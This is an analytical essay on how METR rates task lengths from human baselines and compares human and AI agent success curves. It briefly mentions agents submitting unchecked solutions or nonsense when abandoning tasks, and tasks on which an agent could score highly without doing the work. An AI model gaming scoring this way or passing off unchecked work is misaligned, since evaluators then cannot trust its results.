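The fairer success rate for HCAST is 62%, or 286 successes in 460 attempts. Elsewhere the same paper gives the 286 successes beside a total of 558 attempts, which would be 51%, but that total includes RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach. The 460 attempts may include some at HCAST tasks that the paper did not use. If so, the success rate on the tasks it did use was a little higher.

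People fail more often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that success rates on the longer tasks are often below 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an independent analysis of METR's data, estimates a human success rate of 22% for 16-hour tasks. This estimate is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, and METR has few measured times for tasks that long.

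METR discards an attempt if the baseliner submits a wrong answer, gives up, reaches the eight-hour limit, or breaks a rule such as the ban on AI tools. The total of about 174 discarded attempts doesn't separate these cases, although they are quite different as evidence. A baseliner who reaches the limit has worked on the task for a full day, while one who makes a quick guess and moves on may have worked for ten minutes.

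Wrong answers are a particular problem on HCAST because submitting too early is one of the few single mistakes that can ruin an attempt. Someone who submits a flawed program after three hours might have needed anywhere from 20 more minutes to 20 more hours to fix it. A wrong submission on HCAST removes the baseline altogether, whereas people could retry SWAA's fill-in-the-blank questions, and the time they spent on wrong answers counted toward the successful baseline.

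### METR's two reasons

Kwa and colleagues give a practical reason for the success filter and a principled one. The practical reason is cost. The share of people who finish a task depends on how long they may work on it. For example, 10% might finish within an hour, 40% within four hours and 70% within eight. Fully describing the task's difficulty would take a curve showing this share for every time limit, and METR could not collect enough attempts to draw one for each task.

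The principled reason is that people often failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI model. Some lacked expertise the task required. Others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored. METR's pay scheme also gave contractors an incentive to guess or to quit early and try another task.

The cost argument holds for measuring a separate curve for each task. Estimating even one point on a curve to within 20 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 25 people. At $100 an hour for up to eight hours each, one long task can cost $20,000 before bonuses. METR had spent about $150,000 on all its baselining, which would have paid for seven such tasks.

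Cost is a good reason not to collect hundreds more attempts, but it doesn't justify ignoring the failed attempts METR has already paid for. METR can use them without collecting enough data to draw a full curve for each task. METR (2026) found that a single spread of times fits all tasks reasonably well, so an analyst needs only a task's median to know its whole curve, and failed attempts help to estimate that median.

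Some direct evidence supports the principled reason. METR staff who reviewed the attempts saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability. METR also had contractors fix problems in its own code, and some got stuck on questions such as what DVC (a data management tool) was. AI models consistently knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. A contractor's failure from not knowing a tool is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task is for a model.

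Giving up early is also one of the main ways models fail. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 by cause and found that in 16 the agent had abandoned the task prematurely, submitting either nonsense or a solution it had not checked. An older version of GPT-4 did the same in eight of 31 failed runs. METR counts such a run as a failure for the model but leaves a person's attempt out of the data if it ends the same way.

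That difference in treatment can be misleading when human failures have something to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes might, for example when a task requires guessing. Suppose a task has four equally plausible solutions, each of which takes half an hour to build, and allows only one submission. A quarter of the baseliners pick the right solution, and the task is rated at 30 minutes. A model that also succeeds a quarter of the time would then appear to struggle with half-hour tasks, although it does as well as skilled people.

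Some real tasks may be a little like this. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to task length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", involve guessing a hidden function when there is reason to test it sparingly. If many people also guessed wrong, the time ratings for these tasks are too short, and part of the models' apparent weakness on them comes from the success filter.

### Censored attempts

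If someone works on a task for eight hours without finishing, the task would have taken that person more than eight hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that they know a minimum for the true value but not the value itself. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They cannot leave the survivors out, because the average survival time of those who died would underestimate the average for the whole group.

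METR's success filter leaves out failed and abandoned attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates the effect with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people between one and ten hours and the other between one and 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If METR stops everyone at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, and METR rates both at about four hours. Yet the median person would need five and a half hours for the first task and about 50 for the second.

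About 78% of people would finish the first task in time, but only 7% would finish the second. METR discards the failed attempts, which are the only evidence in its timing data that could distinguish the two tasks.

### An illustration with an eight-hour limit

The size of the bias depends on how close the time limit is to the time people need. The numbers below illustrate this and are not meant to correct METR's ratings. They assume that everyone works until they succeed or eight hours have passed, and that people's times are log-normal with a log standard deviation of ln 2 (about 0.69), so someone one standard deviation slower than typical takes twice as long. METR's own estimate of the log standard deviation is similar, at 0.78.

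Let M be the true median time in hours, meaning the median if everyone could work for as long as they needed. With enough attempts, the geometric mean of the successful times approaches

rating = M × 2^(−φ(a)/Φ(a)), where a = log₂(8/M)

Here a is the number of doublings between the median and the limit, Φ(a) is the share of people who finish in time, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. For an eight-hour task, a is zero and half the people finish. The exponent is then −0.399/0.5, or about −0.8, which gives a rating of 4.6 hours.

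| True median | Share who finish in eight hours | Rating from successes only | Doublings in the rating since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 1.0 hour | |
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours | 0.95 |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours | 0.77 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours | 0.49 |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.6 hours | 0.27 |
| 32 hours | 2% | 6.2 hours | 0.15 |

The one-hour task gets the right rating because almost everyone finishes it. The eight-hour task gets a rating of 4.6 hours and the 16-hour task gets 5.6. The 16-hour task takes people twice as long, but its rating is only about 20% higher. With METR's spread of 0.78, the ratings would be 4.3 and 5.2 hours, a similar gap. A rating computed this way can never exceed eight hours, however long the task is.

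The successful times alone would not be enough to detect the problem. On the eight-hour task, their log standard deviation would be about 0.42 instead of 0.69, because the filter removes everyone slow. Three successful baselines would tend to agree quite well, so the rating would look more reliable than a one-hour task's, even though it is more than 40% too short. METR estimated its figure of 0.78 from successful attempts too, so people's times probably vary more than that.

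If METR rated every long task this way, its trend would look slower than it is. A model series whose true horizon went from eight to 16 hours would appear to have made about a quarter of that progress. Kwa and colleagues likewise say they may be underestimating how fast models improve, because they have less confidence in the ratings of the longer tasks and expect that these may be too short.

However, METR's published ratings differ from the table for the longest tasks, because those often have no successful attempts to average. Under the assumptions above, if four people each attempt a task, the chance that none of them finishes is about 50% for a 16-hour task and 91% for a 32-hour task. When nobody finishes, METR uses an estimate, which is not capped at eight hours.

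METR (2026) had human baselines for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite. The suite includes five RE-Bench problems, which have a fixed eight-hour rating. If these are the same five, which seems likely, none of METR's ratings of eight hours or more comes from averaging successful times, as one would expect under an eight-hour limit.

Switching from measured to estimated times can also make progress look too fast. Suppose METR rates an eight-hour task at 4.6 hours because it counts only successful attempts. Nobody finishes a 16-hour task, so METR estimates its length, correctly, at 16 hours. The tasks are one doubling apart, but their ratings are 1.8 doublings apart. The contributor worried that measured times make easier tasks look even easier, while estimates may make harder tasks look even harder. Counting only successes could therefore hide progress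 among tasks of two to eight hours, then exaggerate it as models move on to tasks that METR could only estimate.

### How much the other failures could matter

The eight-hour limit cannot explain most of the failures on shorter tasks. On tasks rated at an hour and a half, METR's baseliners succeeded only about half the time, and under the assumptions above the limit would have stopped about 1% of them. Nearly all the others who failed must have quit, submitted a wrong answer or broken a rule. How much leaving them out distorts the rating depends on whether they were slower than the people who succeeded.

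If fast and slow people were equally likely to fail, the successes would be a fair sample and the rating of an hour and a half would be right. At the other extreme, if everyone who failed would have taken longer than everyone who succeeded, the rating would describe only the faster half of the baseliners. The true median would then be about 2.6 hours, again assuming log-normal times with the same spread.

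By the same calculation, the true median could be up to 1.5 times the rating at HCAST's overall success rate of 62%, and up to 2.5 times the rating at a success rate of 22%. The real errors should be smaller than this. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which adds the failed attempts back in, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the ratings are biased and too short for METR's average engineer, because the slower baseliners would presumably have needed even longer if METR had let them finish. The ratings instead describe the best performers on each task, who are not always the same people, since different engineers seem to have succeeded at different tasks.

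Whether this is a fault depends partly on whose time METR wants to measure. If a security specialist finishes a task in two hours and a web developer fails it after eight, two hours may be the better rating, because METR wants to time people who would ordinarily do such work. But if two equally qualified specialists attempt it and only the faster one finishes, the success filter also leaves out the slower one, which makes the task look easier than it is for specialists.

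### When survival analysis works

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, offers a way to keep the failed attempts. Each successful baseline enters the calculation as an exact time, and each failed one as a lower limit. The analyst then looks for the median that makes all of these observations together most likely:

likelihood = (product of f(t) over successes) × (product of S(c) over failures)

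Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and S(c) is the probability of needing longer than c, the time at which the attempt ended.

Suppose four people attempt a task, and two finish in four and six hours while the other two are still working at the eight-hour limit. METR's method would take the geometric mean of the two successes and rate the task at 4.9 hours. Survival analysis, assuming a log standard deviation of ln 2, gives a median of 8.3 hours, which is much more plausible because half the people had not finished after eight.

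This works because METR set the limit in advance, regardless of anyone's progress. A person stopped by the limit is no different from anyone else who has worked for eight hours without finishing. Survival analysis assumes the same about every failed attempt, so it gives the right answer only if people who quit after two hours would have needed as long, on average, as people who hadn't finished by then but kept going.

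Now suppose that the two unsuccessful people quit after two hours because they could see that they would need 12. The geometric mean of all four people's true times would be 7.7 hours. Survival analysis gives a median of 5.4 hours, which is closer than METR's 4.9 but still much too short. It uses only the fact that the quitters needed more than two hours, which is true of almost everyone on this task.

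METR's pay scheme encouraged this kind of quitting, so survival analysis would probably correct only part of the resulting bias.

When people stop because of boredom or interruptions, however, METR's principled reason supports keeping their attempts. If people stop for reasons unrelated to the task, survival analysis can safely use their attempts. Discarding them leaves too many fast people in the sample, even if every interruption is pure chance, because slow people have more time in which to be interrupted. If there is a 10% chance of an interruption in each hour, someone who needs two hours will finish 81% of the time, while someone who needs six will finish only 53% of the time.

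The other failures could make survival analysis overcorrect. Someone who submits a nearly correct program after three hours may have needed only a few more minutes, but the method would treat them like anyone else who hadn't finished by then. Assuming log-normal times also implies that everyone would eventually succeed, which is doubtful for an engineer who lacks the necessary background. Including that engineer would lengthen the rating, even though METR did not mean to measure people without that background.

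One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, agreed that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths, but defended leaving out failed baselines because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. That defense is convincing for people who lacked expertise or guessed carelessly, but it is weak for people who were interrupted and does not apply to those who ran out of time. METR could keep the attempts that reached the time limit as censored observations and still exclude people it had matched to the wrong task, provided it decided who was unqualified without looking at whether they succeeded.

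RE-Bench avoids censored completion times because the time is fixed and the score varies. A weak result after eight hours still counts, because it lowers the average score that agents must reach. But METR uses only the scores of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If those who stopped sooner were mostly doing badly, the average is higher than it would have been had they stayed, and harder for agents to reach.

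### Choosing tasks by human success

Besides leaving out failed attempts, which changes a task's rating, METR uses human success to decide which tasks belong in the suite. This selection affects what kind of work the time horizon describes.

METR dropped the five SWAA questions that more than one person had failed, which left 66. When two skilled people fail a question that should take a few seconds, the question may well be ambiguous, so this is a reasonable way to remove bad questions, though it would also remove ones that were clear but hard. If models tended to fail those as well, dropping them made the early models' horizons slightly longer.

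The rule also affects SWAA's 95% success rate. Each dropped question had at least two failures among its three or four attempts. If the total of 249 covers only the 66 remaining questions, adding back the five dropped questions would lower the rate to about 91% or less.

METR required at least one person to have completed each task in the suite, to check that the task was possible with the instructions given. Many of these successes came from METR's own staff or from test runs under different conditions, and Kwa and colleagues did not count them as baselines. A task can therefore qualify for the suite without a successful baseline. In the first version, 21 HCAST tasks had estimated ratings. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version had no valid measured time, in some cases because too few people had succeeded.

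Some check of this kind is necessary because every model would fail an impossible task, and if the task had a long rating, the failures would lower the horizons of the best models in particular. One human success is a fairly weak check, though, since a task can be possible and still be unfair. When METR revised the suite in January, it changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get a high score without doing the work.

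Requiring a human success also keeps impossible tasks out of METR's suite, which makes it different from ordinary long projects. An employer who assigns a month of research often cannot know whether anyone could complete it, and some such projects turn out to be impossible. On new work that nobody has shown to be possible, an agent would probably succeed less often than its time horizon suggests, even if every rating in the suite were exactly right.

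## Can people be scored on the same success curve as AI agents?

METR could also keep the failed attempts and score people the way it scores agents. Every attempt would count as a success or a failure, and logistic regression would fit a curve to how often people succeed at each task length. The human time horizon would be the task length at which that curve passes 50%. Kwa and colleagues tried this with their baseliners and got about an hour and a half.

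The researchers had expected a human horizon of about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task and they reasoned that a person who may work for x hours should have a horizon of roughly x hours. Compared with the human score they measured, AI models were close to overtaking people or had already done so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes.

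A measured horizon of eight hours was probably too much to expect, because the success filter shortens the ratings of long tasks. In the earlier illustration, an eight-hour task is rated at about 4.6 hours, so even perfectly motivated baseliners would have a measured horizon of about that length. The shortfall left to explain is then threefold rather than fivefold.

### Unreliable people or the wrong incentives

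Perhaps skilled people fail at many long tasks. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, points out that METR's baseliners succeeded almost every time on four-second tasks but only about half the time on one-hour tasks. If those rates reflect how reliable people are, it seems unfair to hold agents to a fixed 50% or 80% success rate at task lengths where people do no better.

Kwa and colleagues think the human horizon is artificially low because their pay scheme encouraged people to guess or quit early. Epoch AI finds this convincing enough to keep judging agents by fixed success rates. But the shape of the curve can't settle whether this explanation is right, because people would fail more often on long tasks if they found those tasks harder or if they gave up more readily on a task that might take all day.

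Kwa and colleagues write that "a substantial fraction" of the failures had causes that would not apply to AI models, but they don't give a number. Based on the fitted human curve, if that fraction is the same at every task length, discarding about 43% of the failures would raise the human horizon to 4.6 hours, and discarding about 58% would raise it to eight. Both percentages are plausible, so METR's explanation could account for the whole shortfall.

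METR could check this with the recordings it already has. Reviewers could sort the failed attempts by whether the person ran out of time, made a serious attempt and got it wrong, lacked the background, or quit early. A new experiment would provide better evidence. METR could give each baseliner one long task, with no other task to move on to, and pay a large bonus for finishing it. The present curve predicts a 38% success rate on four-hour tasks. If well-paid people with the right background still did no better, the low success rate would reflect real unreliability.

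### Where the human and AI curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, proposes using the human curve despite its flaws. The proposed measure is the task length at which an agent's fitted curve crosses the human one, or in other words the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as METR's baseliners. The author sees no reason to demand 50% success on month-long tasks when the human curve predicts about 3%. (That figure treats a month as 720 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives about 7%.)

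With h and β for the horizon and slope of each curve, as before, the crossing point t* is given by

log t* = (β_agent log h_agent − β_human log h_human) / (β_agent − β_human)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners. But its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, with a slope of about 0.57 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.38 for the baseliners. The curves cross at about four and a half hours, where both predict 36% success, and the baseliners are more reliable on tasks longer than that.

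Measured this way, AI horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If these trends continue, the first reaches a one-month horizon in December 2026 and the second in November 2030.

Most of this difference comes from the slopes of the two curves. If the slopes stay fixed, each doubling of an agent's 50% horizon adds β_agent/(β_agent − β_human) doublings to its crossing point, or about three for GPT-5. A 6.8-month doubling time for the horizon would therefore mean a doubling time of about 2.3 months for the crossing point, with no change in how fast agents were improving. The rest of the difference comes from AI curves becoming flatter over time.

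If an agent's slope ever matched the human slope, the denominator would be zero and the crossing point infinite. The author therefore expects the measure to follow a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. A standard statistical comparison strongly favored a hyperbola over exponential growth, but the author warns that this result depends on which models are included.

The next model METR measured almost reached that point. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 and a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before it, had a slope of 0.58 and a crossing point of 440 minutes. The author cautions against taking the 840,000-year figure literally, since both curves are close to zero for tasks that long. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.45, its crossing point would be about 1,700 hours.

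The slopes were not very certain. In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting method, which had included an unintended penalty term. Such penalties usually make fitted curves too flat. The LessWrong analysis was done before the correction, so its crossing points use the older slopes.

### If the baseliners had been better motivated

The author tested how much the results depend on METR's baseliners by assuming that well-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5's crossing point then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4, which reverses the order of the two models.

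The table gives success rates calculated from the fitted curves, using rounded slopes.

| Task length | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hypothetical well-motivated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% | 71% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 53% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

The author kept the hypothetical people's success rate at one minute fixed and made the whole curve flatter, so they do better on almost every task, not only the longest ones. Their success rates are within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5's at ten minutes and at one hour. Because the two curves are so close, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way.

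The author's forecast of when AI models will beat people at every task length changes much less. It moves from September to December 2026 with the stronger baseline, and to April 2027 if people succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks. But the forecast depends on the hyperbola being right. When the author extrapolated only the slopes of OpenAI's models, those slopes reached the human slope around 2029.

Agents' 50% horizons have since passed the 16 hours that this stronger baseline assumes for people. Faisal reports horizons of roughly 40 hours for models such as GPT-6 Astra, although that figure comes from a newer task suite.

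### Objections in the comments

One commenter asked for evidence that Claude was already a "supercoder" and suggested that a model implying this must be wrong. The author replied that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's existing baseliners, but that this did not make it better than properly motivated engineers. The author thought the main lesson was that METR needs better human baselines and that its fixed-reliability trends are a poor guide to when AI will reach human level.

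The same comment raised a more damaging possibility, that Opus 4.5's result came from surprisingly poor performance on tasks well below its horizon. The author's own figures fit this, since Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks. Failing short tasks flattens an agent's curve, and for a given 50% horizon, a flatter curve crosses the human curve at a longer task length. If GPT-5 kept its 137-minute horizon but its success rate on ten-minute tasks fell from 90% to 85%, its crossing point would rise from four and a half hours to about 11 hours.

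That happens because a curve with only two parameters cannot fit short and long tasks separately. METR has acknowledged a related problem with its own 80% horizons, which can fall when a model improves on tasks it usually fails.

In another comment, a reader disputed that AI slopes were approaching the human slope. An agent with a flatter curve has a larger ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, and for OpenAI's models this ratio had varied between about 3.5 and 6.8 with no obvious trend. The author replied that a regression on METR's published slopes did find a significant trend for OpenAI's models (p ≈ 0.04, in a one-sided test). Across all companies, the trend became significant only once Opus 4.5 was included. This is weak support for a forecast that depends on the slopes converging, especially if poor results on short tasks helped to flatten the newest slope.

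Another objection was that a 50% chance of success on year-long tasks is hard to interpret for a person, because it is unclear whether someone who failed would still fail if given ten years. The author replied that the answer depends on the kind of task. People can work reliably through a year of simple steps, but a year-long task on METR's trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem. The human curve can't resolve this because it has little data even for one-day tasks.

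### Why the human curve is flatter

The crossing point matters only if the human curve's gentle slope is a fact about people. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human task time explains the agents' results fairly well. People did better than that on long tasks. If they had a constant failure rate and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half, they would complete about 6% of six-hour tasks and under 1% of 12-hour tasks. In METR's data, they were still above 20% at 12 hours. (Ord's own predictions of 12.5% and 6.25% are too high for a constant rate, so the difference is larger than Ord suggests.)

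Hamilton (2026) fitted curves in which the failure rate can change during a task, and found that this rate fell much faster for people than for the best models. Hamilton's explanation is that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, perhaps because they are better at correcting mistakes.

But success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a gently sloping curve can also arise when every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks have higher rates than others. This applies to any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's human curve is well within that limit, with an 80% horizon of about eight minutes and a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations for AI agents,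 but a person who has already solved a task can't attempt it afresh.

Differences between people flatten the human curve too, as Ord recognized. Suppose half the baseliners have a horizon of eight hours and the other half, who are poorly matched to their tasks or quick to quit, have one of 20 minutes. Suppose also that each group's success rate falls as steeply as GPT-5's. Their combined curve has a horizon of 98 minutes and a 20% success rate at 16 hours, almost the same as METR's human curve, and it crosses GPT-5's curve at a little under five hours. Yet GPT-5 is worse than the first group and better than the second at every task length. The crossing point would then result from the mix of people METR hired, since no individual's curve would cross GPT-5's.

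### What the usual comparison leaves out

METR's usual method avoids these problems by leaving out human failures, which makes people look more reliable than they were. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. The fitted curve gives METR's baseliners a 45% chance of finishing such tasks at all, but a reader will assume that a person always finishes them in that time.

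The time rating also omits time spent on failed attempts. At a 45% success rate, an employer hiring from the same pool would need about 2.2 attempts for each completed task. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, a task rated at two hours and 17 minutes would take roughly five hours of paid work. GPT-5 would need two attempts on average if its failures were independent and someone could detect them.

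These figures count every human failure as genuine, even when the person quit because METR's pay scheme made quitting worthwhile. If 43% of the failures were people quitting for that reason, people would succeed on about 59% of tasks at GPT-5's horizon, and GPT-5's crossing point would fall from four and a half hours to about half an hour. METR's data therefore cannot yet show whether GPT-5 was more or less reliable than a motivated contractor on a two-hour task.

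## How much does the time depend on skill and familiarity?

A person's speed on a task depends on general skill, domain expertise and context. General skill is the ability to plan, write and debug code of any kind. Domain expertise is knowledge of a field and its tools, such as how to write fast code for a graphics processor. Context includes familiarity with the specific code, so even a well-motivated contractor would be slower than an engineer who already knew it.

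Context is knowledge of a particular codebase, project or organization that the task instructions leave out. Kwa and colleagues distinguish it from expertise by whether an outsider could have it. An employer can hire an outsider who already knows the tools, but hardly any outsider knows which bugs a package has had before, where in the code to look, or whether the organization prefers a quick patch to a thorough fix.

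People with more skill or familiarity finish a task faster, which shortens its time rating. METR's baseliners have more of some kinds of skill and familiarity, and less of others, than the people who usually do such work.

| | METR's baseliners | Effect on time ratings |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | Probably much better than the average software engineer, but below top engineers | Too short for an average engineer, too long for a top one |
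| Domain expertise | Usually suited to the task, because METR matches people by hand, but sometimes not | Too long where the match is poor |
| Context | Much less than an employee has | Too long for an employee |

The comparisons of general skill are METR's judgment. For context, METR has some measurements.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from the code METR uses to analyze its evaluations. METR staff had to do this work anyway, and no AI model could have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, which made six tasks. They recorded how long the staff who maintain the code took on each task, had contractors attempt four of the tasks, and ran three AI agents on all six.

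Maintainers scored each solution manually, reviewing it as they would a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague submits for approval. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it unchanged, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | Slowdown | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
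|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 16× | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.5× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | no attempt | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 14× | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no attempt | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6× | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Employees can leave a lot out when they describe an issue. The description of issue 8 was a single sentence noting that the resampling behind METR's confidence intervals did not reweight runs. A maintainer knew what that meant and where to make the change, and finished in 20 minutes. The contractor worked for almost two hours and still had changes to make.

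METR summarizes the slowdown as 5 to 18 times, but the evidence for that range is limited. It consists of four contractor times, apparently from one attempt each, and one of those was on a slightly different version of the task. The contractor on Issue 8 had not produced mergeable work, so the 5.5-fold slowdown there is a minimum. The three completed comparisons were all on jobs that took a maintainer about five minutes, so small timing errors change the ratio a lot. The slowdown on Issue 1, for example, would be 27-fold if the maintainer spent three minutes and tenfold if the maintainer spent eight. Maintainers may also have worked out part of the fix while writing the issue, before timing began.

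### Which times predict the agents' results?

Kwa and colleagues found that the agents did about as well as the contractor times would predict and much worse than the maintainer times would predict. The table below is a rough version of that comparison for the four tasks with both times. It uses each agent's horizon on METR's main suite and the suite's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

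| Agent | 50% horizon | Average score | Predicted from contractor times | Predicted from maintainer times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 9% | 13% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 min | 36% | 28% | 76% |
| o1 | 39 min | 43% | 33% | 80% |

The contractor times are a better guide to how agents perform than the maintainer times. Part of the difference comes from issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, but the agents failed it in all of about 30 runs. The two tasks on which agents did well were also the two that contractors finished fastest, though with only four tasks, that would happen by chance one time in six.

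The maintainers' review may have been stricter than the scoring programs in METR's main suite, which would also make agents look worse than their horizons predict. A later METR study supports this. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of about an hour, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, close to the rate predicted from its horizon and the maintainers' times. But when METR reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, it judged that none could be merged as they were. The four that had passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

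So maintainer times predicted success well when tests decided the result and badly when people did. Strict review cannot fully explain the agents' results on METR's own code, because most of their scores there were zero, which meant the work needed a fundamental rewrite. But it may explain some of them, so the study is weaker evidence that the agents did poorly because they lacked context.

The open-source issues also required less context. The projects had thorough documentation, the developers held their discussions in public, and METR gave the agent a working development environment.

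### Does missing context add time or multiply it?

A fixed delay fits METR's four comparisons at least as well as the multiple METR uses to describe the slowdown. The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, about 80 minutes on average. That could be roughly how long it takes to get oriented in an unfamiliar codebase of this size, whether the task is small or large.

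The difference matters little for a five-minute job but a great deal for a long one. The next table converts contractor times into maintainer times under each assumption, taking the multiple to be about 12, the average slowdown.

| Contractor's time | Maintainer's time if context saves 80 minutes | Maintainer's time if context makes work 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
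| 8 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 40 hours | 38 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

An agent that could do a contractor's working week could do nearly a maintainer's week if contractors need a fixed amount of extra time per task, but less than half a maintainer's day if they take a fixed multiple of the maintainer's time. A multiple leaves the doubling time unchanged, while a fixed addition shortens it. With 80 extra minutes per task, an agent whose horizon grows from two to eight contractor hours goes from 40 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes of maintainer time, which is 3.3 doublings instead of two.

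The 18 open-source issues offer a rough check. If the maintainers' 1.3 hours is the right task length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have passed about 44% of them. Adding 80 minutes to each issue lowers the prediction to about 30%, and multiplying each time by twelve lowers it to about 8%. The model passed 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%, which includes the first two predictions but not the third. METR's few trials on SWE-bench Verified show a similar pattern, where contractors took much longer than the annotators estimated on easy problems but about as long as estimated on longer ones.

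The time added by unfamiliarity probably grows with the size of the job, since larger jobs touch more of the code and nobody learns an organization's priorities in 80 minutes. But the evidence falls well short of supporting the use of METR's 5-to-18-fold range for a job of several days.

METR designed its main tasks to need little context, so an employee's advantage on them should be much smaller than on the internal issues. Dividing METR's published horizons by any of these factors would therefore also be wrong.

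### Whose hour is it?

Kwa and colleagues conclude from the internal study that time horizons correspond better to the work of a person with little context than to that of an experienced employee. On its results page, METR likewise suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

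METR's baseliners are experts in their field but new to the task. This is a reasonable standard for the agents, because they also start without context. However, it means METR's ratings probably overstate how long a task would take an expert who does equivalent work every day, as METR acknowledges.

How much an agent saves depends partly on who would otherwise do the task. In the internal study, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review one solution. If a maintainer could do a job in five minutes, reviewing an agent's attempt could use up most of the time saved, although easy issues were generally quicker to review. An employer who would otherwise pay a contractor for 80 minutes could save much more.

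But that employer would still need someone with context to judge the result. When contractors reviewed the solutions, they took eight minutes on average, and their scores agreed much less than maintainers' scores did (correlations of 50% to 60%, against 88% to 91%).

The description "new hire" fits less well on very long tasks, because people learn as they work. A contractor who spends a month on one project knows it fairly well by the end, so a one-month rating would reflect unfamiliarity with the project for only the first part of the work, rather than throughout as a ten-minute rating does. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work as the target for their forecast partly because new hires often begin to produce economic value at around that point, and because an agent that could complete month-long tasks might be able to acquire context as an employee does.

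### Why the success filter does not correct for missing context

Baseliners lack context that an experienced employee has, which makes the ratings too long for that employee. The success filter counts only the baseliners who finished, which makes the ratings too short for METR's typical baseliner. These errors don't cancel out, because they apply to different people. The filter leaves the times of contractors who are faster or better matched to the task but still don't know the project, so the same rating can be too short for an average contractor and too long for a maintainer.

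The two errors need not be the same size. The first depends on how much background a task requires, and the second on the time limit, the pay scheme and how many people give up. The errors also probably affect different tasks, since getting oriented takes a fixed amount of time, which matters most on short tasks, and people fail most often on long ones.

Suppose a contractor takes ten minutes longer than an employee on every task because they need to get oriented. Suppose also that the success filter works as in the earlier illustration, where everyone works until they finish or reach an eight-hour limit.

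| Employee's time | Typical contractor's time | Rating from successful contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 8 hours | 8 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 38 minutes |

For the two-hour task, the errors almost cancel, so an analyst who checked only tasks of that length would find nothing wrong. But the rating for the shortest task is twice the employee's time, and the rating for the longest is little more than half the employee's time. If a series of models progressed from the first task to the last in two years, their time horizon would double every 4.3 months measured in employee time, but every 6.3 months measured in rated time.

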